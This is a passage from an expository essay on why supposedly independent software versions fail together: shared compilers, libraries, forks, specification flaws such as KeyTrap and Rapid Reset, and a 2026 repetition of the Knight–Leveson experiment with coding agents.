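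CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages have a machine-checked proof of correctness, strengthens the inference. Csmith found several bugs in its unproved parts. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the version then under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs. If all the ordinary compilers had given the same wrong answer on some test, a correct CompCert would have disagreed with them, and the hand check should have traced the error to them. This argument applies only to the features that both Csmith and CompCert support.

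Yang and colleagues observed no identical wrong outputs, which is a weaker finding than failure independence. Two compilers can miscompile the same program and print different checksums, and if three others agree on the correct one, majority voting still identifies it. Knight and Leveson counted every coincident failure, so the two results are compatible. Identical wrong outputs matter more to a tester, and the compiler evidence on them is encouraging.

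The compilers fail so rarely that some kinds of dependence are hard to see. In an experiment with a million random programs, GCC miscompiled 54 to 426 programs per million, depending on its version. If another compiler had failed on 2% of the programs that each version miscompiled, roughly the average for pairs in the Knight–Leveson experiment, it would have shared between one and nine failures with that version. Csmith's developers ran many more tests than this over the three years, so they would probably have noticed frequent identical failures, but they could have missed a few.

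Yang and colleagues suggest that differences in the compilers' internal designs explain the result. Each compiler translates a C program into its own internal form and then improves that form in a series of steps, where most of the bugs are. These forms differ widely, so the mistakes do too. Regehr adds that this work has little to do with the C specification, whereas he guesses that more of the difficulty in programs like Knight and Leveson's was in the specification itself. He had half expected the compilers to share errors copied from a subtly flawed algorithm in a standard textbook or research paper, but had found none.

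If this explanation is right, shared errors are more likely in the parts of a compiler that deal directly with the wording of the standard. Csmith mostly doesn't test those parts. Regehr says that correlated failures may well exist in rarely used features such as functions with a variable number of arguments, or floating-point rounding. His group had earlier tested `volatile`, a C keyword that restricts how a compiler may treat a variable, and found that every compiler sometimes got it wrong, but they did not check whether the compilers failed on the same programs. When a reader of the blog pointed out that his method would miss a bug present in every compiler, Regehr agreed and said the only defense was to add more compilers and assume that one of them was right.

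*The problem with differential testing is that at least one of the compilers must get it right* (2013), a post on the blog of Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C programs, describes a possible example from floating-point arithmetic, a test that GCC and Clang both compiled wrongly in the same way. Each reduced the condition to a check of whether a number differs from itself, which is true only for NaN, the value that marks an invalid result. According to the post, both compilers appeared to be using LLVM to generate their machine code, so this may have been one bug in shared code.

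Later compiler studies have also looked for bugs without using a second compiler. *RVISmith* compares the results of equivalent programs compiled by one compiler at one setting, which can in principle expose a bug that every compiler shares. This method found only four new bugs, all crashes, and comparison across compilers and optimization settings could detect every new bug in the study. That supports the view that shared wrong answers are rare, but *RVISmith* acknowledges that better ways of constructing equivalent programs might find more bugs.

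Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations*, adopted a similar method because differential testing cannot detect bugs that every compiler shares. They make a change to a loop that should not affect its result, such as moving a constant calculation out of it, then compile both programs with the same compiler and compare the results. Developers confirmed five of the bugs the method found, three in GCC and two in LLVM. Wu and colleagues do not report that the two compilers shared any of these bugs.

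## Shared code in supposedly separate programs

If GCC and Clang were both using LLVM in the Frama-C example, the tester had two products but only one implementation of the faulty step. Eckhardt and Lee's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that each team writes its own program. Two products that run the same code on an input *x* both fail with probability θ(*x*), the same as one product alone, rather than θ(*x*)².

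A small amount of shared code can nearly double the number of joint failures. In the earlier worked example, 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and two separate versions fail together on 100 inputs in a million. Now suppose that both programs contain the same copied routine, which handles a tenth of the hard inputs and is as error-prone as the rest of the code. On average, the routine causes 100 joint failures per million inputs and the rest of the code causes 90. Differential testing also misses most of the routine's failures, because the routine normally gives the same wrong output in both programs.

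### One library in many products

Most programs get part of their code from libraries, packages of ready-made routines that other people maintain. Every program that uses a library inherits its faults. In September 2023, Google disclosed that a malicious web page could make its Chrome browser write data outside the proper area of memory. The fault was in libwebp, a library that decodes WebP images. In *CVE-2023-4863*, a message to a security mailing list, Solar Designer passed on a list of other products that seemed to have the same problem, including Firefox, Edge, Brave, the messaging app Signal and the password manager 1Password, though he warned that he might have got something wrong.

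A tester who compared these products on WebP images would mostly have been comparing libwebp with itself. If the library had a fault that shifted a color slightly, every product would show the same wrong color. A comparison might still reveal a memory error by luck, because the programs keep different things in the neighboring memory, and the same stray write can crash one and leave another running.

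Programs written in different languages may also share a decoder. OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, links the libwebp flaw to advisories for Python and Rust packages. Such packages often pass the image to a library written in C, so comparing a Python program with a Rust program may mean running libwebp twice.

Products can also contain copies of different ages. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) lists separate updates from the Linux distributor Debian for Firefox, the e-mail program Thunderbird and libwebp itself, which suggests that the two applications carried their own copies. Users have to wait for several updates, but the different ages can help a tester, because a product with a corrected copy may reject an image that a product with the old copy mishandles.

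A product's description sometimes doesn't show which library is inside. Treck makes a library that handles internet connections for small devices such as medical pumps and industrial controllers. In 2020, the security firm JSOF disclosed a group of flaws in it under the name Ripple20. *Vulnerability Spotlight 3*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, lists 19 flaws, four of them with severity scores above 9 out of 10, and puts the number of affected devices in the millions. TechCentral.ie's *Critical flaws in embedded TCP/IP library impact millions of IoT devices* names the medical device makers Baxter and B. Braun and the construction equipment manufacturer Caterpillar among the companies affected.

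According to Tenable's *Ripple20*, device makers had reused and adapted the Treck TCP/IP library for more than two decades, and it was also called QuadNet, GHNet V2, Net+ OS and KwikNet. Someone comparing the network behavior of a device running QuadNet with one running KwikNet could easily believe they were testing two separate implementations.

### Forks and rewritten copies

A fork is a copy of a program's whole source code that a different group then develops on its own. It starts with all the original's faults. Comparing the two programs can expose a fault that one group introduced after the split, because the other program usually lacks it. It can also expose an old fault that only one group has fixed, but not one that neither group has noticed. Treck's library has a fork called Kasago, which the company Elmic sells in Asia. TechCentral.ie considers Kasago likely to have many of the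 same flaws.

Programmers also copy single routines and adapt them. Markus Oberhumer wrote the LZO decompression code in 1994. It was very fast, and engineers put it into the Linux kernel, media players and NASA's Curiosity rover. In June 2014, the security researcher Don Bailey reported an integer overflow in the code in his advisory *LMS-2014-06-16-1* (Bailey, 2014). An integer overflow happens when a number grows too large for the space the program gives it. The program then continues with a wrong value, in this case a wrong length for a block of data.

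Many companies rewrote the LZO code for their own systems. Bailey (2014), in *Raising Lazarus*, explains that they always started from Oberhumer's code and all inherited the overflow. He lists six open-source decoders with the fault, including two in the Linux kernel and one each in the video projects Libav and FFmpeg. He describes the decoders as noticeably different from one another, yet all six still had the overflow after twenty years of rewriting.

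The fault's effects varied between programs. Bailey thought that attackers could realistically take control of programs that used the Libav and FFmpeg decoders. He thought that attacks on Oberhumer's own library could practically cause only crashes and memory corruption, and that no attack on it was practical on 64-bit computers. The ZFS file system in Solaris and FreeBSD used a vulnerable decoder, but passed it blocks too small to cause the overflow.

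These differences might have exposed the fault in a comparison. One decoder might have crashed where another returned an error, and the same source code might have behaved differently on 32-bit and 64-bit computers. But the overflow required a far larger input than testers usually generate, which may help explain why it lasted so long.

Bailey counts LZ4, a newer compression format, as a variant of LZO and finds a slightly changed form of the same mistake in it. Yann Collet, who wrote LZ4, published a rebuttal. Solar Designer (2014), in *LMS-2014-06-16-6*, called its tone too bitter but pointed readers to its technical reasons for considering the flaw less serious in LZ4. Bailey's post doesn't include any LZ4 code, so it doesn't establish that Collet's decoder descends from Oberhumer's. If Collet wrote his decoder independently, he and Oberhumer made a coincident mistake, as Knight and Leveson's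 students did.

### Ports, test vectors and reference programs

A port is a translation of a program into another programming language, often line by line. It keeps the original's logic, including any mistakes, but not behavior that depends on the language. A C program that writes past the end of an array may silently corrupt other data, whereas the same line in Java stops the program with an error. Whole numbers in Python don't overflow. Comparing a C program with its port can therefore expose overflows and memory errors, as well as translation mistakes.

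Comparing a program with its port can't expose a mistake in the reasoning they share. If the original parser doesn't check for surplus bytes, neither does a faithful port, and both return "cat" for the record containing "cats". Knight and Leveson's reference program was also a port, and reviewing the translation would not have caught a misunderstanding of geometry in the FORTRAN original.

Programs can also have the same fault without sharing any code. Designers of a file format or an encryption method often publish test vectors, which are sample inputs with their expected outputs, and programmers correct their code until it reproduces them. If one of the expected outputs is wrong, every program that passes gives the same wrong answer for that input. Comparing the programs won't reveal the error, although a programmer whose code fails the test may find it by checking the specification.

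Gaps in the test vectors probably matter more than errors in them. If no vector contains surplus bytes, a parser can pass every test without checking for them, and several teams may then consider their parsers finished. Popov and Littlewood described this effect for teams that share a test suite. Comparing the parsers would still expose the missing check if at least one team had included it.

A *reference implementation*, a program that other programmers treat as the standard, can spread faults more widely because it gives an expected output for every input. If the reference parser returns "cat" for the "cats" record, team C may remove its correct check, just as it might after being outvoted. Its program then has the reference parser's fault, even though the team wrote every line itself. A later comparison can expose the reference parser's faults only on inputs that the team never tried on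 it, or where the team followed the specification instead. An error in the specification can spread to every program in a similar way.

### Flaws that operating systems have in common

The cases of libwebp, Treck and LZO show that inherited faults can spread widely, but not how common they are. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues studied this for operating systems in *OS diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2011), to find out whether a service that runs on several different systems could survive an attacker who knows a flaw in one of them. The figures below come from their extended version, *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2013).

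The data came from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of security flaws. Each entry has an identifying CVE number and lists the products the flaw affects. Garcia and colleagues collected 2,563 entries from 1994 to 2011 for eleven server operating systems, and removed duplicates and entries that were disputed or too vague. For each pair of systems, they counted how many of the remaining 2,270 entries listed both.

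| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both | Share of the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSolaris and Solaris | 31 | 426 | 27 | 87% |
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 | 84% |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 | 37% |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 | 31% |
| Debian and Ubuntu | 213 | 90 | 15 | 17% |
| OpenBSD and Red Hat | 153 | 444 | 11 | 7% |
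| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 | 560 | 2 | 1% |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 | 334 | 0 | 0% |

Systems with a common ancestor shared far more flaws than unrelated ones. Sun released OpenSolaris in 2008 from the code of Solaris. OpenSolaris shared almost all its flaws with Solaris, including one that entered the database in 2007, before OpenSolaris existed. OpenBSD and FreeBSD both descend from a version of Unix developed at Berkeley. OpenBSD had about 28 times as many flaws in common with FreeBSD as with Windows 2003, although the database listed twice as many flaws for Windows 2003 as for FreeBSD.

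Much of the overlap came from applications shipped with the systems rather than from the operating systems themselves. Garcia and colleagues read every entry and sorted the flaws by the part of the system they affected. Leaving out applications cut the number of flaws shared by Debian and Red Hat from 66 to 28. Counting only the remaining flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network cut it to 13. Under this strictest count, 18 of the 55 pairs of systems had no flaw in common, compared with nine when every flaw counted. The figures of 18 and nine come from the study's table of pairs, while its text gives 21 and 11.

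Under the strictest count, 130 flaws affected two operating systems, 43 affected three and only seven affected more. A flaw in handling TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, affected three BSD systems and three versions of Windows. Garcia and colleagues point out that operating systems often reuse networking code. But separately written programs can also share a flaw because they follow the same protocol, and the database doesn't record which explanation applies.

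Garcia and colleagues concluded that a careful choice of operating systems could avoid most shared flaws, and their preferred set of four was OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003. Some of the eleven systems they studied have since disappeared, so the lasting result is the contrast between related and unrelated systems.

### What the vulnerability records leave out

The way the database lists flaws can hide shared code. Garcia and colleagues excluded flaws listed under a component, such as the Linux kernel, instead of under an operating system, so a kernel flaw that affected Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat could be missing from all three lists. They acknowledge that this would make their counts of common flaws too low. The Linux distributions shared fewer flaws than Garcia and colleagues had expected, which they attribute to each distribution customizing its kernel and system software. The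 missing entries are another possible reason, and a plausible one for Debian and Ubuntu, since Ubuntu is derived from Debian yet shared only 15 flaws with it.

One inherited fault can also receive several CVE numbers. Bailey's advisory lists the overflow in Oberhumer's library as CVE-2014-4607. The report archived by Openwall (2014), which hosts a security mailing list, lists the flaw in Libav's decoder as CVE-2014-4609, and the one in LZ4 is CVE-2014-4611. Anyone who counted flaws by CVE number, as Garcia and colleagues did, would record this fault as three separate flaws in three unrelated products.

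The libwebp flaw caused similar confusion. Someone asked in a message archived by Openwall (2023) whether Apple and Google had each given the same flaw a separate CVE number, tied to their own products instead of the library. At that time, the official record for Google's number described a flaw in Chrome and didn't mention libwebp. OSV's entry, last modified in August 2026, names both Chrome and libwebp and lists a second CVE number for the same flaw. A researcher who counted shared flaws in September 2023 could have missed this one.

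The count of shared flaws could also be too high, because Garcia and colleagues could not tell whether the reporter of an entry that listed several systems had confirmed the flaw in each or only suspected it. But researchers examine popular products more closely, so a little-used system may share more flaws with others than anyone has reported. Garcia and colleagues didn't compare source code, partly because they had no access to Windows code, and they list such a comparison as future work.

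A count by company gives a different impression. Garcia and colleagues cite Rajnovic's finding that 21% of the 2,356 vulnerability notes published by the American agency US-CERT between 2000 and 2010 described flaws affecting more than one vendor. They caution that the notes cover many kinds of software besides operating systems, and that the National Vulnerability Database recorded about 18 times as many flaws over the same period. So there is no single rate of sharing for software in general.

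### Counting implementations

Suppose a tester has five products that open the same kind of image. Three of them embed decoder D, and the other two each have their own decoder, E and F. The tester therefore has only three implementations of the decoder.

The number matters even if the tester only wants to know whether the products agree. Suppose a randomly chosen decoder fails on a particular input with probability 0.1, and all failing decoders give the same wrong output.

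| Arrangement | Every product wrong, so no difference | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five products with five separate decoders | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| Five products with three decoders, one vote per product | 0.1% | 10% |
| The same products, one vote per decoder | 0.1% | 2.8% |

A tester who believes that the five products use five separate decoders underestimates the chance of a silent failure by a factor of 100. Majority voting is affected even more. The three products with decoder D always agree and form a majority, so decoders E and F never affect the result, and a vote among all five products is right exactly as often as decoder D alone.

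The tester can also blame the wrong product. Suppose the three products that use decoder D give one output and the other two products give another. This happens if only D fails, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%, or if E and F both fail while D is right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9%. The three products are therefore wrong in nine out of ten such cases, although they are the majority. If the tester counts one vote per decoder instead, D is outvoted two to one and is correctly suspected.

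The number of independent implementations depends on which part of the products the tester is examining. Chrome and Firefox have separate JavaScript engines, so they count as two in a test of JavaScript, but as one in a test of WebP images if both use libwebp. Forks are harder to count. If decoder E began as a copy of D, the two are one implementation for faults older than the split and two for most later ones. The tester can report a range, in this case two to three decoders, and use the lower number when claiming that agreement means the answer is right.

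To make the count, the tester has to know what each product contains. Many companies publish a dependency list, also called a software bill of materials, which gives the names and versions of the outside packages in a product. If decoder D appears on three lists, the tester can group those products. But a list may omit a routine that a programmer pasted in years ago. Names can also hide shared code, since QuadNet and KwikNet would look like different libraries to anyone who didn't know their history.

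Code-clone detection searches programs for similar passages, so it can find a pasted routine that no dependency list mentions. Simple detectors compare the text. Better ones can also match copies with renamed variables, either by replacing every variable name with the same placeholder or by comparing the structure of the statements. The tester usually needs the source code, although some detectors compare compiled programs. Heavy rewriting can still hide a copy. For example, an engineer who reorganizes a decompressor to run faster may keep a faulty length calculation while changing most of the lines around it.

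Both methods can miss a port. The original program is not a component of the port, so a dependency list would not normally include it. Most clone detectors compare programs in one language, and a C routine and its Python translation share few sequences of symbols. The tester has to look for other traces, such as a copyright notice, a comment that credits the original, matching function names or an early entry in the project's history.

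Similar behavior can also suggest shared code. When a specification leaves a choice open, separately written programs should sometimes differ, so two programs that repeatedly make the same unusual choice probably have a common origin or a common reference program. Likewise, if two decoders shared several odd mistakes that no other decoder had, a tester would have good reason to count the two as one implementation.

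## Misreadings and flaws in the specification

Even programs that share no code are written from the same specification, so a tester can confirm that three decoders have separate histories and still see them all fail together.

If a passage in the specification is ambiguous and teams read it differently, their programs disagree, and comparing their outputs reveals the disagreement. If a passage is misleading and most teams misread it in the same way, their programs agree on a wrong answer. If the design itself is flawed, all the programs will be unsafe even if every team reads the document correctly and implements it without error.

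### One passage, three outcomes

Suppose the authors of the one-page file format add a way to avoid repeating data:

> Records are numbered in order. A record may refer to earlier records by number. The parser must replace each reference with the data of the record it refers to.

The passage doesn't say whether numbering starts at 0 or 1. If a file contains "cat", then "dog", then a reference to record 1, a parser that counts from 1 returns "cat" for the reference and one that counts from 0 returns "dog". The comparison reports a difference, and the authors add to the specification that numbering starts at 1.

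The new text can still be misread. An earlier line on the page defines a length of 0 as padding, not a record, so padding isn't meant to be counted. But a programmer who reads "numbered in order" will probably count everything that has a length byte. If the file contains "cat", some padding, "dog" and a reference to record 2, the reference should return "dog", but a parser that counts the padding returns nothing.

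A comparison exposes a misreading only if some teams make it and others don't. If each of three teams independently misreads the passage with probability *q*, and always in the same way, their parsers are all wrong with probability *q*³ and all right with probability (1 − *q*)³. In the remaining cases, the parsers differ.

| Teams that misread the passage | All three right | Parsers differ | All three wrong |
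|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27% | 72.9% |

The parsers differ equally often in the top and bottom rows, so a tester can't tell from the number of reported differences which row applies. In the bottom row, nearly every answer the parsers agree on is wrong, and when they differ, the odd one out is right nine times in ten.

Now suppose every team reads the passage correctly. An attacker writes a file whose first record contains ten bytes. The second record consists of ten references to the first, so it expands to 100 bytes, and the third consists of ten references to the second, so it expands to 1,000. The tenth record expands to ten billion bytes, although the file is only a few hundred bytes long. Every correct parser tries to produce them all and runs out of memory or time.

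Like the login servers that reveal which names have accounts, these parsers have no fault. A fuzzer that detects crashes could find the problem if it happened to build such a file, but differential testing would miss it because every parser would behave alike. A parser that stopped expanding a record at a million bytes would be safe, but it would violate the specification.

### How often the specification is to blame

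Bishop found that in most early multi-version experiments, many of the faults were similar, and that the similar faults came mainly from the specification. Programmers tended to catch their own design and coding mistakes early, so specification faults made up a large share of the faults that remained.

In an experiment at the Karlsruhe nuclear research center in Germany, programmers wrote three versions of a reactor shutdown program from one specification, each in a different language. The researchers found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Eighteen faults remained after acceptance testing, and 10 of them were specification faults. If those 10 were among the original 12, testing had removed more than 90% of the other faults but only two of the specification faults. Specification faults probably survived because testers work from the same document as the programmers, and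 someone who reads an incomplete passage has no reason to test the missing case. In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault.

The Project on Diverse Software had teams in England, Norway and Finland write a simple reactor protection system. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good. When the researchers compared the programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults were in only one version and two were in two versions, so in each case at least one team had read the requirements correctly and the comparison could reveal the mistake. It would not have revealed a misreading shared by all three teams.

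The count missed at least one shared fault. In a follow-up project, researchers repeated the comparison with early versions of the programs and found a common fault in the final versions, which everyone had thought were perfect. The cause was an incorrect acceptance test that all the programs had passed, so its error had the same effect as an error in the specification.

These proportions don't hold for every project. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification, although a 2026 repetition with coding agents revealed an ambiguity in it about angles.

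### Writing the specification more than once

To keep one specification from misleading every team, a project can write several. John Kelly and Avizienis tried this in an experiment with 18 versions and three specifications, each in a different specification language (a notation for describing what a program must do). The experiment still found 21 related faults. According to Knight and Leveson, one person wrote all three specifications, so they were independent only in their syntax.

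Rewriting a passage in another notation can force its author to settle a point that English leaves vague, but it can't supply a case the author never thought of. An author who forgets about padding in the file format will leave it out of all three versions. Knight and Leveson don't say how many of the 21 faults came from the specifications, so the figure shows only that three notations were not enough to prevent related faults.

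Ramamoorthy's group tried to prove that its two independently written formal specifications were consistent. The attempt exposed faults, which the group repaired before the programmers could copy them into code.

Comparing two specifications instead of two programs has an advantage over testing, because a proof of consistency covers every input, not just the ones somebody tried. But like differential testing, it misses shared errors. If both specifications omit the padding, or both start from a wrong account of what the reactor needs, they will be consistent but wrong.

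Bishop thinks that formal notations reduced the faults caused by incomplete or ambiguous specifications, but he is less convinced that projects should routinely write more than one specification. The specifications may differ in meaning, so two programs can disagree even if each correctly implements its own. He expects projects to use one good specification method unless they can prove that several specifications are equivalent, as Ramamoorthy's group did.

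### Answers sent to every team

Programmers will have questions about the specifications, however many there are. In the NASA experiment, the twenty teams asked an average of 150 questions each, or about 3,000 in total, and Bishop describes the coordinator as overloaded. The Iowa–Rockwell teams, who started from a better document, asked an average of 11.

The usual practice is to send each correction to every team and check that they all act on it. In Avizienis's earlier six-language experiment, the two faults that versions shared came from illegible text and from a failure to respond to a change in the specification. The Iowa–Rockwell project changed its procedures to prevent both problems, and found no specification faults after acceptance testing.

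But a wrong answer also reaches every team, and even a right one may pass the questioner's view of the problem on to the others, who might have thought of it differently. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover such links between teams. They call anything random that affects both teams a common influence. Let E be the answer that both teams receive, and let θ_A;E(*x*) be the probability that team A's program fails on input *x* once E is known. Then:

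P(both fail on *x*) = θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*) + Cov(θ_A;E(*x*), θ_B;E(*x*))

Eckhardt and Lee's model has no covariance term for a fixed input, but one appears here because a bad answer makes both teams more likely to fail on that input.

Suppose 30% of parser teams would count padding if left alone. One team asks about it, and the coordinator sends every team an answer that is right 95% of the time. The teams always follow it.

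| Arrangement | One parser wrong | Two both wrong | Three all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| One answer sent to every team | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A separate answer for each team | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |

In the middle row the formula gives 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.05, almost all of which is covariance. The shared answer makes each parser six times less likely to be wrong, but it helps a pair of teams much less, and it makes three teams more likely to all be wrong than if nobody had answered. Without an answer, three parsers would differ 63% of the time on a suitable test, and somebody would then reread the passage. If the shared answer is wrong, the parsers always agree, so the test doesn't reveal the error.

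The bottom row assumes that a different person answers each team and that these people make mistakes independently. Salako and Strigini prove that when two teams work in the same way, replacing one common influence with two separate influences of the same kind never raises the average joint failure rate. Popov and Littlewood's result about shared test suites is a special case. The proof requires everything else to stay the same, which is hard to arrange. For example, abolishing the answers would raise each team's error rate back to 30%.

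The researchers found no general rule for deciding whether teams should communicate. The answer depends on how many errors the communication removes and how many it spreads, and a project can seldom estimate either. They mention that the designers of the Boeing 777 decided against diverse application software because they thought isolating the teams would impede communication. The researchers think this overlooks the option of limited communication, since teams that communicate a little may do better than either isolated teams or a single team.

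### Designs that every program followed

Reading a specification more carefully does not fix flaws in its design. Bishop warned that adding more versions could lead to "high conformity to the wrong specification", and this has since happened with several internet standards.

Programs called resolvers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn names such as example.com into numeric addresses. DNSSEC is an extension that lets the owner of a domain sign its records so that resolvers can check them. A domain may have several keys, and each signature carries a short number, the key tag, that indicates which key to try. Because two keys can have the same tag, the standard requires a resolver to try every matching key until one works. Since 2013 it has also recommended trying every signature. The purpose was to keep a domain reachable even if some of its keys were wrong or out of date.

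Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, exploited this requirement in an attack called KeyTrap. Their domain had 582 keys with the same tag and 340 invalid signatures, so a resolver following the standard had to make 582 × 340 = 197,880 checks before giving up. A single response stalled most of the resolvers they tested for two to seventeen minutes. It stalled BIND 9, the most popular one, for more than 16 hours because BIND also chose the next key inefficiently.

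All eleven resolver programs tested were vulnerable. Two of these are releases of Windows Server, so the eleven represent at most ten separate implementations. Four large public DNS services, including Google's and Cloudflare's, were also vulnerable. The requirement to try every key dates from 1999, and BIND had followed it since 2000.

Heftrig and colleagues found the flaw by analyzing the standards. Others had already worried about keys with the same tag, and one student project had looked for an attack without finding one. Comparing resolvers' answers would not have exposed the flaw, since each resolver eventually returned the correct one, an error message. Comparing their speeds would have pointed mainly to BIND's inefficiency. Comparison might even have made matters worse by making a protective limit look like a bug. The resolver Knot accepted at most 126 keys, which cut its stall to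 under a minute, but its developers treated that limit as a bug and removed it.

One part of the attack relied on a vague passage in the standard. A parent domain publishes hashes (short fingerprints) of the keys that belong to a domain below it, and the standard doesn't make clear how many of these hashes a resolver must check. Every resolver that Heftrig and colleagues tested checked all the hashes against all the keys, so a malicious domain could make a resolver calculate more than 1.8 million hashes. Because the resolvers all handled the ambiguity the same way, it produced no disagreement for differential testing to detect.

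The patches violated the standard. The first ones limited the number of failed checks to 32 in Akamai's resolver, 16 in Unbound and zero in BIND. Heftrig and colleagues got around these limits, in one case by sending hundreds of valid signatures, which caused no failures. The first patch that withstood every variant of the attack also allowed at most four keys with the same tag and capped the total number of checks for one type of request. The limits have little effect on legitimate domains, because only two of a million popular domains had any keys with the same tag, and neither had more than two such keys. But resolvers with different limits can now disagree about a valid, unusual domain, so differential testing will report a difference that did not exist when all the resolvers were vulnerable.

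The TLS protocol, which encrypts web connections, let the two sides renegotiate their keys and identities in the middle of a connection, but nothing tied the new negotiation to the old one. An attacker sitting between a browser and a server could open a connection to the server, send the start of a request, and then pass on the browser's opening messages as if they were a renegotiation. The server would treat the attacker's text and the user's as a single request from the user. Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa of PhoneFactor made the flaw public in November 2009, and Martin Rex, an engineer at SAP, independently described the attack on the mailing list of the group that maintains the standard.

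The vulnerability record for the TLS flaw, CVE-2009-3555, lists Microsoft's web server and the separate libraries OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS, among other products. All of them accepted the spliced connection, as the protocol allowed. A library that didn't support renegotiation would have refused it, but a tester would probably have attributed the refusal to a missing feature. An early 2010 addition to the protocol fixed the flaw by making each renegotiation include proof of the negotiation before it.

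Attackers were the first to find a flaw in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to load web pages. A browser can send many requests over one connection, each in its own stream, and can cancel a stream at any time. The server limits how many streams may be active at once. Coopersmith (2023) explains in *CVE-2023-44487* that an attacker who opens streams and immediately cancels them never reaches the limit, but the server still has to set up and tear down each one. The attack became known as Rapid Reset.

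Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) reports that the company, which protects websites from denial-of-service attacks, noticed unusually large ones from August 25, 2023. They peaked at about 201 million requests per second, nearly three times Cloudflare's previous record, and came from only about 20,000 machines. Cloudflare attributes the method to an unknown attacker. Google faced a larger attack of 398 million requests per second, according to Kiner and April's *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (2023). *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Vulnerability, CVE-2023-44487* (2023), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, identifies the vulnerability as a flaw in the protocol and reports attacks through October.

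On the day of the disclosure, Coopersmith listed 15 open-source projects that had published something about the flaw, including the library hyper, which the linked page describes as unaffected. Implementations could differ because the standard lets clients cancel requests but also advises developers to track the use of such features and set limits on it. Comparing servers might therefore have shown one cutting off a client that another kept serving, but only if the tester had sent a flood of canceled requests and recorded more than the pages returned.

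The limits that developers added in 2023 did not always stop a close variant of the attack. The standard requires a server to reset a stream when the client breaks certain rules. In August 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv University disclosed that a client could break those rules on purpose to make the server cancel streams. *MadeYouReset* (Forster, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports that most major implementations already had adequate protection, partly because of their defenses against Rapid Reset. The vulnerable servers didn't accurately track the resets they sent.

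## Programs written by language models

People wrote nearly all the programs described so far, and the cost of hiring more teams limited how many versions a project could compare. Language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and code, have almost removed that cost. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) report paying about $9 for 4,260 short Python programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

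Inexpensive versions of a program help a tester only if they don't all fail together. Two programs from one model have the same origin, and companies train different models on much of the same text. Knight and Leveson's students shared lectures and textbooks, and Ron and colleagues list the equivalent links between models as shared training text and, for some models, a common lineage.

### The launch interceptor again

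In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for editing files and running programs. They tested 23 models across five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model to write one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Every agent received the original specification word for word, fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs, and the function that compares numbers to six digits. The instructions did not suggest an algorithm.

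Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Most of the other 21 failed for reasons unrelated to geometry, since twelve produced no usable program and five crashed immediately. The remaining four gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code notes that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

Ron and colleagues wrote a new reference program in Python, checked it with 82 tests, and ran all 48 versions on the same million random inputs. As in 1986, a version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs. The worst version failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, much like the students' version 22.

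The average version failed on 387 inputs in a million, compared with 698 for the students' versions. This is weak evidence that agents program better than people. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower failure rates than the 1986 experiment. The specification has also been public for decades, so some of the models may have trained on solutions to it.

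Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.36 if the failures had been independent (*z* = 29.20 by Knight and Leveson's method). The results for each language separately are more lopsided.

| Versions | Number | Joint failures predicted under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
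| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

Shape of Code's calculation gives slightly higher counts for each language, between 424 and 426, and higher predictions, such as 6 for Pascal. In Ron and colleagues' figures, joint failures were 3.7 times as common as predicted across all the versions, but 155 times as common as predicted across the Pascal versions. The worst version explains most of this difference. It failed so often that by chance alone it would fail together with other versions about 85 times, which is most of the 115 joint failures predicted for all the versions. Without it, the prediction would be about 31.

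### One mistake in eighteen programs

Ron and colleagues also compared the versions in pairs. The 21 versions that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so matching versions form groups. With 21 versions, 121 matching pairs are possible only if there is one group of 16, which contains 120 pairs, and one separate pair. The 16 programs in the large group, which all failed on the same inputs out of a million, were written in three languages and came from more than one agent product.

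The other published totals fit a pattern in which the sixteen versions all fail on the same 419 inputs, and two more versions, including the worst one, fail on those inputs and on others. The separate pair fails together on another ten inputs, and the last version fails alone. On each of the 419 inputs, 18 of the 48 versions would then be wrong, so the difficulty function would be about 0.375 there and close to zero almost everywhere else. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 students' versions failed on the same input.

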